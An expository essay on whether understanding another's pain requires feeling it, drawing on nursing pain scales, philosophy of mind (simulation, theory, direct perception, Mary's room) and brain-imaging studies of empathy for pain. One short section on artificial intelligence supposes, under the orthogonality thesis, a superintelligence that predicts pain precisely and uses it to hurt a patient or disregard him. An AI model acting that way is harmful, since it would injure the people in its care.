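# Whether understanding another's pain requires feeling it

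## What it could mean to understand another's pain

Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists study how people understand another's pain and whether doing so requires feeling some of it. According to simulation accounts, we understand others by running our own mental processes on their situation, while according to theory accounts, we infer what they feel from general knowledge about minds. Researchers disagree partly about what "understand" means, since the word covers several achievements and a person can manage one without the others.

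A nurse is changing the dressing on a man's burned forearm. The procedure often causes intense pain because, according to *The Role of Dexmedetomidine in Burn Care*, adhesive dressings pull on damaged skin and disturb newly formed tissue. The man winces and draws his arm back, and the nurse concludes that he is hurting. This is attribution of pain, which means judging that someone is in pain, what kind of pain it is and how strong it is. Nurses can do part of this from a checklist. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *A Painful Reality* (2016) describes the FLACC scale, which is widely used for children. The nurse scores the child's face, legs, activity, crying and how easily the child can be consoled. Similar scales exist for adults in intensive care. *Person-Centred Pain Measurement in the ICU* reports that most of the nurses who used two of them on burn patients thought the items reflected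 the pain of procedures (72% for one scale, 80% for the other). A nurse can score these scales without feeling anything herself, though she may.

Even people who attribute pain to others daily often do it poorly. In *Patients' and nurses' ratings of pain and anxiety during burn wound care* (1989), patients and nurses independently rated 126 dressing changes. Their ratings were related, but not strongly, and the patient's age seemed to affect the nurses' ratings but not the patients' own. Prkachin, Solomon and Ross (2007), reviewing research on carers' ratings, cite an early study in which the correlation between nurses' and patients' ratings was 0.38, so one set of ratings accounted for about 14% of the variation in the other. Nurses also tend to rate pain lower than patients do. *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* reports that, among 75 intensive-care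 patients who could speak for themselves, 33% of the patients' scores were 4 or more, compared with only 18% of the nurses' scores. Some of this gap may come from how patients and nurses use the scale rather than how they perceive the pain. A patient presumably compares today's pain with the worst he has known, while a nurse compares it with the pain of other patients on the ward, so the two could perceive the same pain and still give different scores.

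The nurse can also predict what will hurt. She knows that a dry dressing will hurt more than a soaked one, that some patients feel less pain when they do the washing themselves, and whether the edge of the wound will hurt more than the middle. She may have learned this from a manual and from watching many patients. Prediction is easier to check than most kinds of understanding, because the patient's next reaction shows whether she was right.

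She could do both of these things well and still not know how the pain feels to the man who has it. Grasping what pain is like means knowing how it feels, as distinct from knowing that it occurs. This difference has also come up in medicine. When a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) set out to revise the association's definition of pain, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues wrote to complain that the old wording confused two questions: what it is to be in pain, and how anyone can tell that someone is. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) recount the exchange in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*. Attribution answers the second question. Grasping what the pain is like would answer the first for this man's pain. This is the hardest of the achievements to test, because the nurse could have learned almost anything she might tell us about the pain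 from other patients' descriptions.

Understanding another's pain could also mean being moved to relieve it. The nurse has to clean the wound, but she can slow down, ask for more analgesia, or let the man rest. A torturer attributes and predicts pain with some skill but wants more of it. A frightened relative at the bedside may badly want the pain to end while having little idea what it is like or which movement will make it worse. Neither case shows that someone can grasp what pain is like and remain unmoved, which is the possibility philosophers argue about.

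### The parts of pain

What it means to understand another's pain depends on what pain is. Under the definition the IASP adopted in 2020, pain is an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles an experience that does. The notes to the definition distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus. Nociception can occur without pain, and people can feel pain even when a doctor finds no injury. According to the notes, people learn the concept of pain through their life experiences, and speech is only one of several ways to express it.

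Pain is usually divided into sensory, affective and evaluative parts. In *The McGill Pain Questionnaire* (1975), the psychologist Ronald Melzack gave patients three classes of words for describing what they felt. Sensory words such as "throbbing" or "scalding" describe the sensation's quality, timing and location. Affective words such as "sickening" or "terrifying" express distress. Evaluative words such as "annoying" or "unbearable" sum up how bad the whole experience is. In *The Anatomy of Suffering* (2016), Zaki, Wager and colleagues keep the first two groups and call the third "cognitive". They also divide pain into smaller ingredients, including location, intensity, arousal, the pull on attention, the urge to make the pain stop and what the person learns for next time. Most of these occur in other states too (anger is arousing, and a loud noise grabs attention), so on their view only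 the particular combination distinguishes pain. Philosophers use "evaluative" in another sense. David Bain's evaluativism, for instance, is the view that a pain is unpleasant because the experience represents a bodily disturbance as bad for the person, which makes evaluation part of the affective component.

Experiments have changed one of these parts of pain while leaving another unchanged, so the distinction is more than verbal. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), hypnotic suggestions changed how unpleasant volunteers found a noxious stimulus without changing how intense it seemed. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, changed with the unpleasantness, but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps touch on the body, did not. *Cortical representation of the sensory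 dimension of pain* describes the converse experiment, in which suggestions changed the pain's intensity and activity in the somatosensory cortex changed too. These results show relative specialisation rather than complete separation, and they depend on what hypnotised people reported. Animal studies, which don't rely on verbal reports, also support the distinction. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* reviews experiments in which researchers blocked opioid receptors in the front part of the cingulate. A painkiller still reduced the animals' heightened sensitivity to touch, but they no longer came to prefer the place where they had received it, apparently because they no longer found the relief worth seeking.

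People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, say that a pinprick or a burn causes them pain but show no sign of minding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* distinguishes them from patients who have had a lobotomy or taken morphine, who still react to a sudden jab but are no longer bothered by lasting pain. A nurse can learn a good deal from a wound about where the pain is and perhaps whether it burns or aches. But two men with the same wound, one of them on morphine, may differ in how much the pain bothers them, which is what makes pain matter to the person who has it.

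### Sharing, knowing and caring

Nobody literally feels another's pain. Philosophers call pain private because the patient knows his pain by feeling it, and nobody else can know it that way. Whatever the nurse feels is her own state. Vicarious feeling is an unpleasant state that another's pain causes in an observer and that resembles the pain in some respect. The nurse has it if her own forearm smarts as she peels back the gauze, or if she feels something like the patient's dread.

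Psychologists call it emotional contagion when an observer catches another's feeling without keeping track of whose it is. The standard example is a baby who cries because another baby is crying. Affective empathy is sharing another's feeling while knowing that the other is its source. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, the neuroscientist Tania Singer (2025) sets four conditions for it: the observer is in an affective state, the state is similar to the other's, seeing or imagining the other's state brought it on, and the observer knows this. Cognitive empathy is working out what another feels, whether or not one feels anything too. Singer classifies it as theory of mind, the general ability to attribute beliefs, desires and emotions to others, rather than as empathy.

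Two further states, empathic distress and compassion, are responses to another's suffering. Empathic distress, which older work calls personal distress, is self-focused discomfort at that suffering, as when the student nurse has to leave the room. Singer describes it as empathy so intense that the line between self and other blurs. That theory of how the distress arises may not fit every case, since the student could feel faint at the sight of the wound without ever confusing the man's arm with her own. Compassion is concern for a sufferer together with the wish that the suffering end. It does not require feeling what the sufferer feels, and on Singer's account warmth or even love can accompany it. Much of social psychology calls compassion "empathic concern", which makes the vocabulary confusing.

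The social psychologist Daniel Batson, in *These Things Called Empathy*, a chapter from 2009, counted eight things to which researchers apply the word "empathy":

- knowing what another person thinks and feels
- taking on the posture or matching the neural responses of someone one is watching
- coming to feel as the other feels
- projecting oneself into the other's situation
- imagining how the other feels
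- imagining how one would feel oneself in the other's place
- feeling distress at the other's suffering
- feeling for the other, which is compassion

Batson insists that these are separate psychological states, not components of a single thing. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, instead treats sharing and understanding others' states as components of empathy, defined as the ability and tendency to do both. The choice of definition affects how one reads the evidence. A finding that empathy leads to helping concerns either compassion or shared feeling, depending on how the laboratory defines empathy. A brain-imaging study of "empathy for pain" may have measured only a response to pictures of injured hands.

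Researchers also disagree about whether an observer's vicarious feeling can itself be pain. Zaki and colleagues noted that it could be under the IASP's older definition, which included any unpleasant experience that people describe in terms of tissue damage. For example, a person who watches a friend hit her hand with a hammer may report a crushing sensation in his own. The 2020 definition dropped the reference to description and requires a resemblance to the experience associated with tissue damage, which probably still includes the crushing sensation but not a general unease. Zaki and colleagues advised asking which components such states share with pain, rather than whether they count as pain. This seems right, and it suggests that the phrase "resembles the pain in some respect" may be too broad. If the nurse shares only the man's arousal, a near miss on the motorway might have given her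 the same feeling.

### Four claims

The claim that understanding another's pain requires feeling it can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

1. Understanding another's pain requires feeling something of it on every occasion.
2. Understanding another's pain requires having felt pain oneself at least once.
3. Feeling something of another's pain makes one's understanding of it more accurate.
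4. Feeling another's pain, or fully understanding it, brings a motive to help.

The claims about what understanding requires are the easiest to challenge, since one clear counterexample would disprove either of them. If someone attributes pain correctly while feeling nothing, then attribution does not always require feeling, and the nurse with her checklist already makes that likely. It is much harder to refute the claim that grasping what pain is like requires feeling. People born unable to feel pain are the natural test of whether one must have felt it once, but what they show depends on whether one asks them to recognise pain, to predict it or to know what it is like. A person could also need to have felt pain before without needing to feel it now, much as someone who has tasted coffee can think about its taste without drinking any.

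The claim about accuracy is statistical, so it could be true even if feeling is never strictly necessary, and a single insensitive nurse with excellent judgement would not refute it. Testing it requires many observers, some measure of how much each one shares the feeling, and the sufferers' own reports to compare with the observers' judgements. The claim could be false if strong feeling distracts observers from the person in pain.

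The claim about motive combines two claims. The first is that shared feeling tends to cause people to help. Experimenters can test this by giving observers a chance to help and, separately, a chance to walk away, since distress and compassion may lead them to act differently. The second is that full understanding by itself includes or produces the wish that the pain stop. Experiments can provide only indirect evidence about this claim, because its defenders can always reply that an observer who did not care had not fully understood. That reply may be legitimate, but it needs an independent account of what full understanding is.

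### What brain imaging measures

Much of the evidence about shared feeling comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which does not record the firing of neurons. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner tracks changes in blood oxygenation, the BOLD signal, and that researchers rely on a link between neural activity and blood flow to interpret them. A typical study compares the signal between two conditions, such as watching a needle enter a hand and watching a cotton bud touch it, in each voxel, a small block of tissue that holds a very large number of neurons. Felt and observed pain can therefore raise the signal in the same voxel through different neurons, as Zaki and colleagues warn. Inferring a mental state from brain activity (reverse inference) is also risky because the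 anterior insula and the cingulate cortex, where felt and observed pain most often overlap, respond to arousal and attention without pain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region responds in 90% of painful episodes and in 60% of painless but arresting ones. If the two sorts of episode are equally common, only 60% of the region's responses occur during pain. The signal itself is also in recent dispute. Epp and colleagues reported that in many voxels it moved in the opposite direction to oxygen use. A reanalysis of their data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, found that 77.2% of voxels could not be firmly classified either way once differences between participants were taken into account, and traced most of the apparent conflict to noisy estimates of oxygen use. Rises in the signal held up better than falls in the reanalysis, which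 is somewhat reassuring because claims of overlap between felt and observed pain mostly concern rises.

### Why the question matters for artificial intelligence

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defended, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Some people believe that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, would set about reducing suffering once it fully understood what suffering is. If the thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee this. A system might predict better than any nurse which movement will hurt a patient most, and use the prediction to spare him, to hurt him, or to finish the dressing sooner regardless of his pain. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it leaves open how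 likely an indifferent superintelligence is and whether engineers could build one that cares. To refute the thesis by appealing to understanding, one would have to show both that intelligence at that level necessarily includes a grasp of what pain is like, and that no human or machine can have this grasp without wanting the pain to stop.

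## Philosophical accounts of how we know that others hurt

Philosophers long explained our knowledge of other people's pain as an inference from analogy, an argument they associate with John Stuart Mill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* describes it, an observer sees a man cry out and knows that pain makes her do the same. She infers that his behaviour probably has a similar cause and concludes that he is in pain. The inference rests only on her own case, which is weak evidence about everybody else. She must have felt pain at some time to know that it makes her cry out, but she need not feel anything while she draws the conclusion.

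More recent accounts disagree about what happens between seeing someone's behaviour and knowing that they are in pain. Suppose a man on a train sips iced water, winces and presses his palm to his jaw. The woman opposite has never met him, but she decides that he has toothache and won't drink the rest of the water.

### Simulation

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed simulation accounts in 1986, and Alvin Goldman followed in 1989. All three were reacting to the idea that we understand one another by applying a theory. De Bruin (2010) explains in *Mind in practice* that Goldman's later version has three steps. First, the woman creates pretend states meant to match the man's: a molar pain set off by cold, a wish to be rid of it, and a belief that there is a pharmacy at the next station. She then feeds these into her own decision-making, which normally turns her real beliefs and desires into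 real decisions. Here it runs "off-line", disconnected from action, and produces a pretend decision to leave the water and get off at the next stop. Finally, she attributes that decision to the man.

She has to keep the pretence separate from her own decisions and attitudes. If she acted on the pretend decision, she would get off the train herself. If she let her own quirks influence the pretence (perhaps she refuses painkillers on principle), she would predict her own behaviour instead of his. Goldman calls keeping these quirks out "quarantine".

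Gordon thinks the woman should imagine being the man in his situation, rather than imagine herself with his toothache. She therefore doesn't work out what she would feel and then attribute it to him. Heal's version, which she calls co-cognition, is thinking about the same subject matter as the other person. If the man is wondering what to do about a bad tooth, the woman can follow his thinking by wondering about it too, using the same ability to reason about teeth and pharmacies. This explains how she understands his planning better than it explains how she understands his pain, because a throbbing molar is not a line of thought that anyone could follow.

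None of these versions requires the woman's jaw to hurt. In *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, the philosophers de Vignemont and Jacob (2012) adopt Goldman's distinction between two kinds of imagining. One is supposing that something is the case, which is enough for working out what would follow. The other is enacting a state, which means creating a rough copy of it in oneself. In visual imagery, the usual example of enactment, the visual system takes its input from memory instead of from the eyes and produces an image instead of a percept. De Vignemont and Jacob think that people can run their pain system off-line in the same way. If the woman enacts the toothache, she may well feel something unpleasant, but merely supposing that he has it is enough for her to predict that he will leave the water.

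The simulation explains how she knows what he will do next, but not how she knows that he hurts, because she put his toothache into it as an input.

Simulation can also fail because people differ. If the man is terrified of dentists and the woman is not, she will expect him to telephone one and he won't. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949, well before anyone had proposed simulation under that name, that people act so differently that crediting them all with inner processes like one's own goes against the evidence. Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher, concluded more harshly that someone who projects the result of her own simulation understands only herself in the other's situation. Zahavi (2008), in *Simulation, projection and empathy*, argues that to set aside, or quarantine, those of her states that differ from the man's, the woman must already know which ones differ, which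 is what she wanted to find out. This seems to me too strong if it is meant to rule out simulation altogether, since a rough idea of him, such as his approximate age and that he looks frightened, would let her correct for many of the differences, though she would have to get that idea from something other than the simulation.

### Mirroring

Goldman came to think that people recognise basic emotions in faces by a simpler, automatic process, and he considered four ways it might work. An observer might try out candidate emotions until one produced the expression she sees. She might instead copy the expression with her own face and so bring on the emotion, or her brain might represent what copying it would feel like without using the facial muscles. Goldman preferred a fourth, more direct mechanism, in which seeing the expression triggers the neural basis of the same emotion in the observer.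 Although this involves no pretending, he counts it as simulation because the observer's state resembles the other person's. He wrote that the observer's own experience of disgust is the causal basis for attributing disgust to others.

Mirroring is therefore the part of the simulation account that clearly involves feeling. The best evidence for it comes from patients who can no longer feel disgust or fear after brain damage. De Vignemont and Jacob note that some of these patients also cannot recognise the emotion in a face, although they still understand it as a concept. Zahavi accepts that the two impairments occur together but not that this shows simulation, since the same brain area could be used for both feeling an emotion and recognising it without feeling being a step in recognition. He also doubts that activity in that area amounts to an emotion if the person feels nothing. If he is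 right, mirroring may be common and still be weak evidence that observers feel anything.

When the man on the train winces, mirroring could give the woman a brief unpleasant feeling. She would not learn from it that the pain is in his tooth rather than his ear. It could mislead her if he were an actor rehearsing, or if her own headache made her read too much into his face.

### Theory, and mixtures of the two

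Theory accounts rely on general principles that connect mental states to their causes, to each other and to behaviour. The woman notices the wince, the hand on the jaw and the cold water. She has learned that cold hurts a damaged tooth, so she infers toothache. She also knows that people avoid what has just hurt them, so she expects the sufferer to avoid the water. Dentists can go through the same steps with better generalisations, without feeling any pain themselves. They know, for example, that pain that lingers after the cold has gone suggests an inflamed pulp.

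Goldman objected that theorists' attempts to state the principles were weak, which was odd if everybody used them constantly. He also doubted that children of four to six were sophisticated enough to apply them. These complaints have some force for beliefs and desires but less for pain, because people can write down workable generalisations about what hurts and how it shows, such as those in the nurses' checklists, and even a small child knows that falling over hurts.

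The theory account is weaker when applied to individual cases. A woman who relies on generalisations to infer that a man has toothache may be wrong, because generalisations describe only what usually happens. He may instead have an inflamed sinus, which can also make the upper teeth ache. If he is a stoic, she will underestimate his pain, and simulation would not obviously correct her estimate. She also cannot learn from the inference how the toothache feels, beyond words such as "stabbing" that she may have picked up from other people.

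Few philosophers now defend either account in a pure form. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich hold that people predict one another's reasoning by running their own inference mechanisms, but rely on stored information to work out what others want or perceive. Karsten Stueber distinguishes basic empathy, an inner imitation that lets us recognise others as creatures with minds, from reenactive empathy, in which we go through their reasoning for ourselves, with general knowledge in a supporting role. On a mixed account like Nichols and Stich's, the woman would infer the toothache from the cues and then simulate what a person with toothache decides to do, and she could do both without feeling anything. On Stueber's account, recognising the toothache might involve some echo of the man's state, though she might not notice it.

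Hybrid accounts can fail where their two parts meet. If the woman infers that the man has a toothache when he has a sinus infection, her reasoning will be about the wrong complaint, however sound it is. Hybrid accounts are also harder to test than their rivals, since a defender can attribute almost any finding that one half can't explain to the other half. I still think some hybrid is likely to be true, because the woman can plainly use both methods. The open question is when she uses each.

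### Seeing pain in a face

Scheler thought that all such accounts wrongly assume that an observer sees only bodily movements and has to infer what lies behind them. In his view, we perceive joy in laughter and pain in tears, and we separate the body from the mind only afterwards, by abstraction. He used this against the argument from analogy. That argument requires the woman to notice that the man's wince looks like her own, but she feels her own winces and hardly ever sees them. The two winces are alike in that both express pain, so she must already see his face as expressing pain before she can draw the analogy.

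Someone can see an emotion in this way without sharing it. Zahavi recounts Scheler's three ways of looking at a crying child. An observer might see only distorted facial muscles, which would be pathological. She might see the distress and remain indifferent, or see it and feel compassion. Zahavi uses "empathy" for what the last two cases share, which is seeing the distress. Empathy in this sense requires no matching feeling, so a sadist can empathise with his victim. Zahavi's own example is an assailant's fury, which a person can recognise while feeling only fear. Any emotion the observer has is a reaction to what she has already understood, so it cannot explain how she understood it.

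Zahavi compares three ways of getting to know the taste of papaya juice: theorising about it, imagining it and drinking it. He thinks seeing pain in a face is more like drinking than like the other two, though he does not claim that the woman has the man's toothache or knows it as he does. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because someone who drinks the juice finds out what it tastes like, but someone who sees a wince probably does not find out what the toothache is like. García Rodríguez (2021), in *How emotions are perceived*, goes further than Zahavi and claims that we can perceive others' emotions completely, including how they feel to the person who has them. Even if that were true of rage, it would be hard to extend to a toothache, because a wince does not seem to show exactly how the toothache feels. De Vignemont (2010), in *Knowing other people's mental states as if they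 were one's own*, is more cautious, holding that pain is private but other people can still know of it.

In 2011, Jacob argued that the direct-perception view faces a dilemma. If pain or anger is itself visible in behaviour, the view amounts to behaviourism, the doctrine that mental states consist only of behaviour and dispositions to behave. If it is not, behaviour alone is not enough to tell what the other person feels, and the observer must make assumptions about the context. García Rodríguez denies that the first option leads to behaviourism. Zahavi accepts something close to the second. He grants that the same shake of the head means different things on different occasions, and that people rarely see an expression on its own outside psychology laboratories. But he does not think this makes perception indirect, because context affects what we see in general.

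Some of the remaining dispute is about what "empathy" means. Jacob (2015), in *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences*, reserves the word for experiences that resemble the other's state. He and de Vignemont argue that perceiving cues is neither necessary nor sufficient for empathy, since hearing about someone's pain can also cause it and people often see pain without empathising. Neither point counts against Zahavi if he is only explaining how we recognise pain we can see. The woman on the train may well see directly that the man hurts and still have to think of the iced water to know that the pain is in his tooth. If he were hiding it well, she would not see that he hurts. Whether or not she recognises his pain and its source, she need not feel any pain herself.

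### What sharing a pain would take

The accounts so far concern how one person knows that another hurts. De Vignemont and Jacob ask what it would take to share the pain as well. They imagine a baby boy being vaccinated while his mother holds him. His six-year-old sister sees the needle, tenses and braces her own shoulder. She feels contagious pain, which is about herself. The mother suffers over her son's pain without imagining a needle in her own arm, and only she feels empathetic pain. The nurse probably feels sorry for the boy, and de Vignemont and Jacob remark that she might do her job less well if she shared his pain.

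They set out conditions that the mother meets and the others do not:

1. Affectivity: the observer is in some affective state.
2. Similarity: her state resembles the other person's.
3. Causal path: the other person's state causes hers.
4. Ascription: being in her state makes her aware that the other's state is causing it.
5. Caring: she cares about the other's affective life.

The first three conditions closely resemble those Tania Singer sets for affective empathy. The fourth is stricter than it may look. Suppose a woman catches a colleague's anxiety without knowing why she feels anxious, and someone else then tells her that he is anxious. Her anxiety resembles his, he caused it, and she knows he is anxious. But de Vignemont and Jacob do not count this as empathy, because her own anxiety did not contribute to her knowledge of his.

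This makes feeling a source of understanding by definition, so they have to explain how it could be one. If the mother shares her son's feeling before she believes he is in pain, it is unclear why feeling bad should lead her to believe anything about him, since the sister feels bad too and thinks only of her own shoulder. If the mother has the belief first, it is unclear why it should hurt, or why anyone would take on a painful experience to learn what she already knows. They conjecture a solution based on the distinction between the sensory and affective parts of pain. Ordinary pain has a location, but the mother imagines only the unpleasantness, so she expects to feel pain somewhere in her body and doesn't. This mismatch makes her aware that the source of her distress is her son's pain.

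I do not find this convincing. The mother could infer from such a mismatch that she is not injured, but not whose pain is causing her distress, or even that the cause is pain rather than, say, bad news she has half forgotten. To connect this unlocated distress to her son, she must have noticed the needle and his screaming, and then she hardly needs the distress to know that he hurts. Jacob himself later wrote that empathetic pain requires the resources of mindreading, another name for theory of mind. To explain why anyone would take on this burden, he says that people who do not care merely attribute pain, while people who care attribute it empathetically. That may be true, but it makes the feeling more a result of caring than a way of finding out that someone hurts.

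John Michael and Francesca Fardo criticised the theory on other grounds, questioning how far an empathiser has to share the other's state and whether brain imaging is evidence that she does. In the theory, activity in the insula and cingulate cortex is treated as a sign that the observer is imagining the unpleasantness of pain. If that reverse inference from brain activity to mental state fails, the similarity condition loses most of its evidence. The condition might still be a reasonable definition of sharing, but it would be uncertain how often anyone meets it.

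The philosopher Joel Smith offers a counterexample to the causal condition, which requires that another's pain cause one's empathy with it. One volunteer sits in a waiting room while another receives electric shocks in a soundproof room next door. The first imagines the second's pain and seems to empathise with it, though the pain cannot affect him. Jacob replies, among other things, that if the second volunteer had secretly been anaesthetised, the first would have "mis-empathized". This shows that there must be a pain for the empathy to be correct, but not that the pain must cause the empathy.

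The caring condition matters most for whether shared feeling leads people to help. De Vignemont and Jacob include it because observers' brains respond less to the pain of people who have treated them unfairly, among other cases. But a weaker response is still a response, and Jacob concedes that such findings leave open another possibility, that empathy is the default and something has to hold it back. One should also be careful about what follows from the condition. If nobody counts as empathising unless they care, then it is no discovery that empathisers care, and a sadist who winces with pleasure at his victim's agony is excluded by the wording alone. (Even that depends on what "care about" means, since he takes a close interest in how his victim feels.)

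De Vignemont and Jacob concede in passing the most telling point against the claim that we must feel pain every time we attribute it to someone else. A person who has never had an attack of vertigo on a particular cliff can know that her companion is having one there, from his behaviour and her grasp of the concept. They say that a person can likewise believe someone else is in pain without experiencing pain herself.

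### Must one have felt pain?

A different argument concerns knowing what pain is like. Its best-known form is Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision from inside a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. In a parallel case about pain, Mary has never been hurt but knows everything that neurology and dentistry can teach. She could tell at once that the man on the train has toothache, and probably which tooth is causing it. If she then bites on a cracked molar of her own, it is natural to say that she learns something new about him.

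Jackson used the case of Mary to argue that physical facts are not all the facts. Most of the literature debates whether he was right, but even opponents who think that Mary learns no new fact usually allow that she gains something. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow hold that she gains the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. On Goldman's account of mental concepts, a person who attributes a state to someone else must already understand which state it is, and that understanding comes partly from introspection. Someone who simulates another's pain must therefore have felt pain before, whether or not she feels it now.

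On any of these readings, the argument supports a need for past experience. When Mary's tooth stops hurting, she keeps the memory, or the ability, and can use it next year to understand a stranger's toothache. A defender of the stronger claim could answer that keeping an ability is different from using it, and that to grasp what the stranger's toothache is like now, Mary must imagine it vividly, which is itself a little unpleasant. De Vignemont and Jacob would presumably agree that such imagining involves some vicarious feeling. But this would show only that one way of using her understanding involves feeling, not that she must feel something to have that understanding, still less to know that he has a toothache.

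The requirement of past experience also needs qualifying. It is unclear how similar the earlier pain has to be. A woman who has had earache but never toothache can surely imagine toothache to some extent, and Scheler thought it ridiculous to say that only bereaved parents can understand bereaved parents. The pain-insensitive patients whom de Vignemont and Jacob discuss do not resolve this question, since they could still have migraines. Lewis added that experience is only the usual way to gain the relevant abilities. If surgeons could put Mary's brain into the state that a toothache would have left it in, she would have the same abilities without ever having been in pain. So the argument makes past pain the normal way to grasp what another's pain is like, and perhaps the only way open to people as they are, without showing that it is necessary in principle.

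Patients who lost disgust or fear as adults complicate this in another way. They had felt the emotion for years but still failed to recognise it in faces. Recognising an emotion in a face therefore seems to depend on being currently able to feel it, rather than on having felt it before or feeling it at that moment. Recognition tests do not show whether these patients also forgot what the emotion is like.

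### Humane understanding

In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Olivia Bailey (2022) argues that empathy, which she defines as emotionally charged, imaginative perspective-taking, is the only source of what she calls humane understanding. This is the direct apprehension of another person's emotion as intelligible, meaning that it makes sense given how things look to that person. Bailey thinks this understanding is worth having and that fully virtuous relations with other people require it.

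Toothache is an awkward case for Bailey's account, because a throbbing nerve is not a response to how things look. The man's dread of the dentist is a better one. The woman may learn that he had a brutal extraction as a boy and infer that his dread is only to be expected. She can then explain his dread and probably predict it correctly. But she understands him humanely, in Bailey's sense, only if she takes up his point of view with enough feeling that the drill and the reclining chair strike her, too, as things to dread. She needs to feel something like his fear, but she does not need to feel any pain in her teeth.

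This is probably the most defensible version of the claim that understanding requires feeling on each occasion, and it is much narrower than the original. Its weak point is the word "only". A person who reasons her way to the conclusion that the dread is intelligible has apprehended something about it, so the claim that empathy is the sole source depends on what "direct" means. If it just means "with feeling", the thesis is true but trivial. For the thesis to be substantive, the reasoner must miss something about why the dread makes sense, beyond lacking an experience, as Bailey needs. People who have had their grief accurately explained back to them by someone unmoved will suspect that she does, but it is hard to turn that suspicion into an argument.

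Bailey also sees a limit to empathy. In *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination*, she considers the old idea that seeing the world through another's eyes often requires imagining oneself with a different character, or what she calls sensibility. If a fearless woman imagines herself in a frightened man's place in the dentist's chair but keeps her own temperament, she will find little to fear. She may conclude that he is a coward, and be more confident of it because she tried to see things his way.

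## Brain imaging of felt and observed pain

If observers mirror another person's pain, some of the brain activity that accompanies their own pain should also occur when they learn that someone else is hurting. Neuroscientists call this activity a shared representation if the brain uses it both in having a pain and in responding to another's. Brain scans can show that the same activity occurs in both cases, but it is much harder to show that the brain uses it to understand the other person.

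### The couples experiment

Tania Singer's team looked for such activity in couples and published the results as *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). Singer recalled in an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that they scanned the woman while her partner sat next to the scanner. Sometimes she received a painful shock, and sometimes she saw a signal that he was receiving one.

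The anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate responded both to the woman's own pain and to the signal that her partner was in pain. The posterior insula, the somatosensory regions and a part of the cingulate further back responded only to her own pain. Volunteers with higher empathy scores also showed more activity in the anterior insula and cingulate. Singer's team concluded that empathy involves the affective part of pain, such as how bad a shock feels, but not the sensory part, such as where it is felt.

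The design may have favoured this result. The woman saw a signal rather than an injured hand, so she had hardly any sensory detail to share. She also loved the man and might have been upset by any bad news about him, such as the loss of his job, so some of the activity may not have been specific to pain.

### The dispute over sensory cortex

Other laboratories soon found the same overlap. Lamm, Decety and Singer (2011), in *Meta-analytic evidence for common and distinct neural networks*, combined whole statistical maps from nine studies and, separately, the coordinates of peak activity from 32. Empathy for pain consistently activated the anterior insula on both sides and part of the cingulate, and this activity overlapped with activity during felt pain.

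Activity in other brain regions depended on how the volunteers learned of the pain. Pictures of body parts in painful situations activated regions that help people understand actions. Abstract cues, like the signal in the couples experiment, activated regions that people use to think about other minds, such as the temporo-parietal junction. Only the pictures activated somatosensory areas, which probably explains why Singer's team found no response to another's pain there.

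Recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity also offer evidence for sensory sharing. Riečanský and Lamm (2019) review many of these recordings in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*. When people watch a painful event rather than a harmless one, certain rhythms over the sensory and motor cortex weaken, as they do when that cortex is active. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* describes an experiment in which this kind of response in the primary somatosensory cortex varied with how intense the observed sensation seemed. An observer's sensory cortex may therefore register something about how strong the other person's sensation is, not just that something bad has happened.

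But the somatosensory cortex also responds when people watch someone being touched harmlessly or just moving. Riečanský and Lamm think the sensory and motor responses to another's pain belong mainly to a system for defending one's own body. For example, a cook who sees a knife slip towards a colleague's thumb has good reason to pull back her own hand, whether or not she shares his feelings.

A larger pooled analysis also found a difference of degree. Fallon, Roberts and Stancak (2020), in *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, compared 39 studies of observed pain (1,112 participants) with 180 studies of felt pain (2,605 participants). Both kinds of pain activated the anterior insula and cingulate, parts of the frontal lobe, and the supramarginal gyrus, a region of the parietal lobe. Felt pain activated the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex and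 the posterior insula more consistently than observed pain did. Fallon and colleagues note that some researchers have labelled the supramarginal activity as secondary somatosensory cortex, so whether felt and observed pain overlap in sensory cortex depends partly on where one draws its border.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sensory cortex often responds to some extent when a person sees a body being injured, though it responds far more reliably when the person is injured. They still disagree about the function of the weaker response to seeing an injury.

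### Why overlap is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher measures activity at four points in the anterior insula, where 0 is the resting level. A volunteer's own pain produces the values (3, 1, 3, 1), and seeing someone else's pain produces (1, 3, 1, 3). The mean is 2 in both cases, so the region as a whole responds equally strongly to both. Every point is also above its resting level in both cases, so even a point-by-point test finds overlap everywhere. Yet the points that respond most to felt pain respond least to seen pain, and the correlation between the two patterns is −1, the lowest possible value.

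Researchers usually blur their scans slightly to help line up brains that differ in shape. This can completely hide the difference between the two patterns. For example, averaging each pair of neighbouring values turns both patterns into (2, 2, 2).

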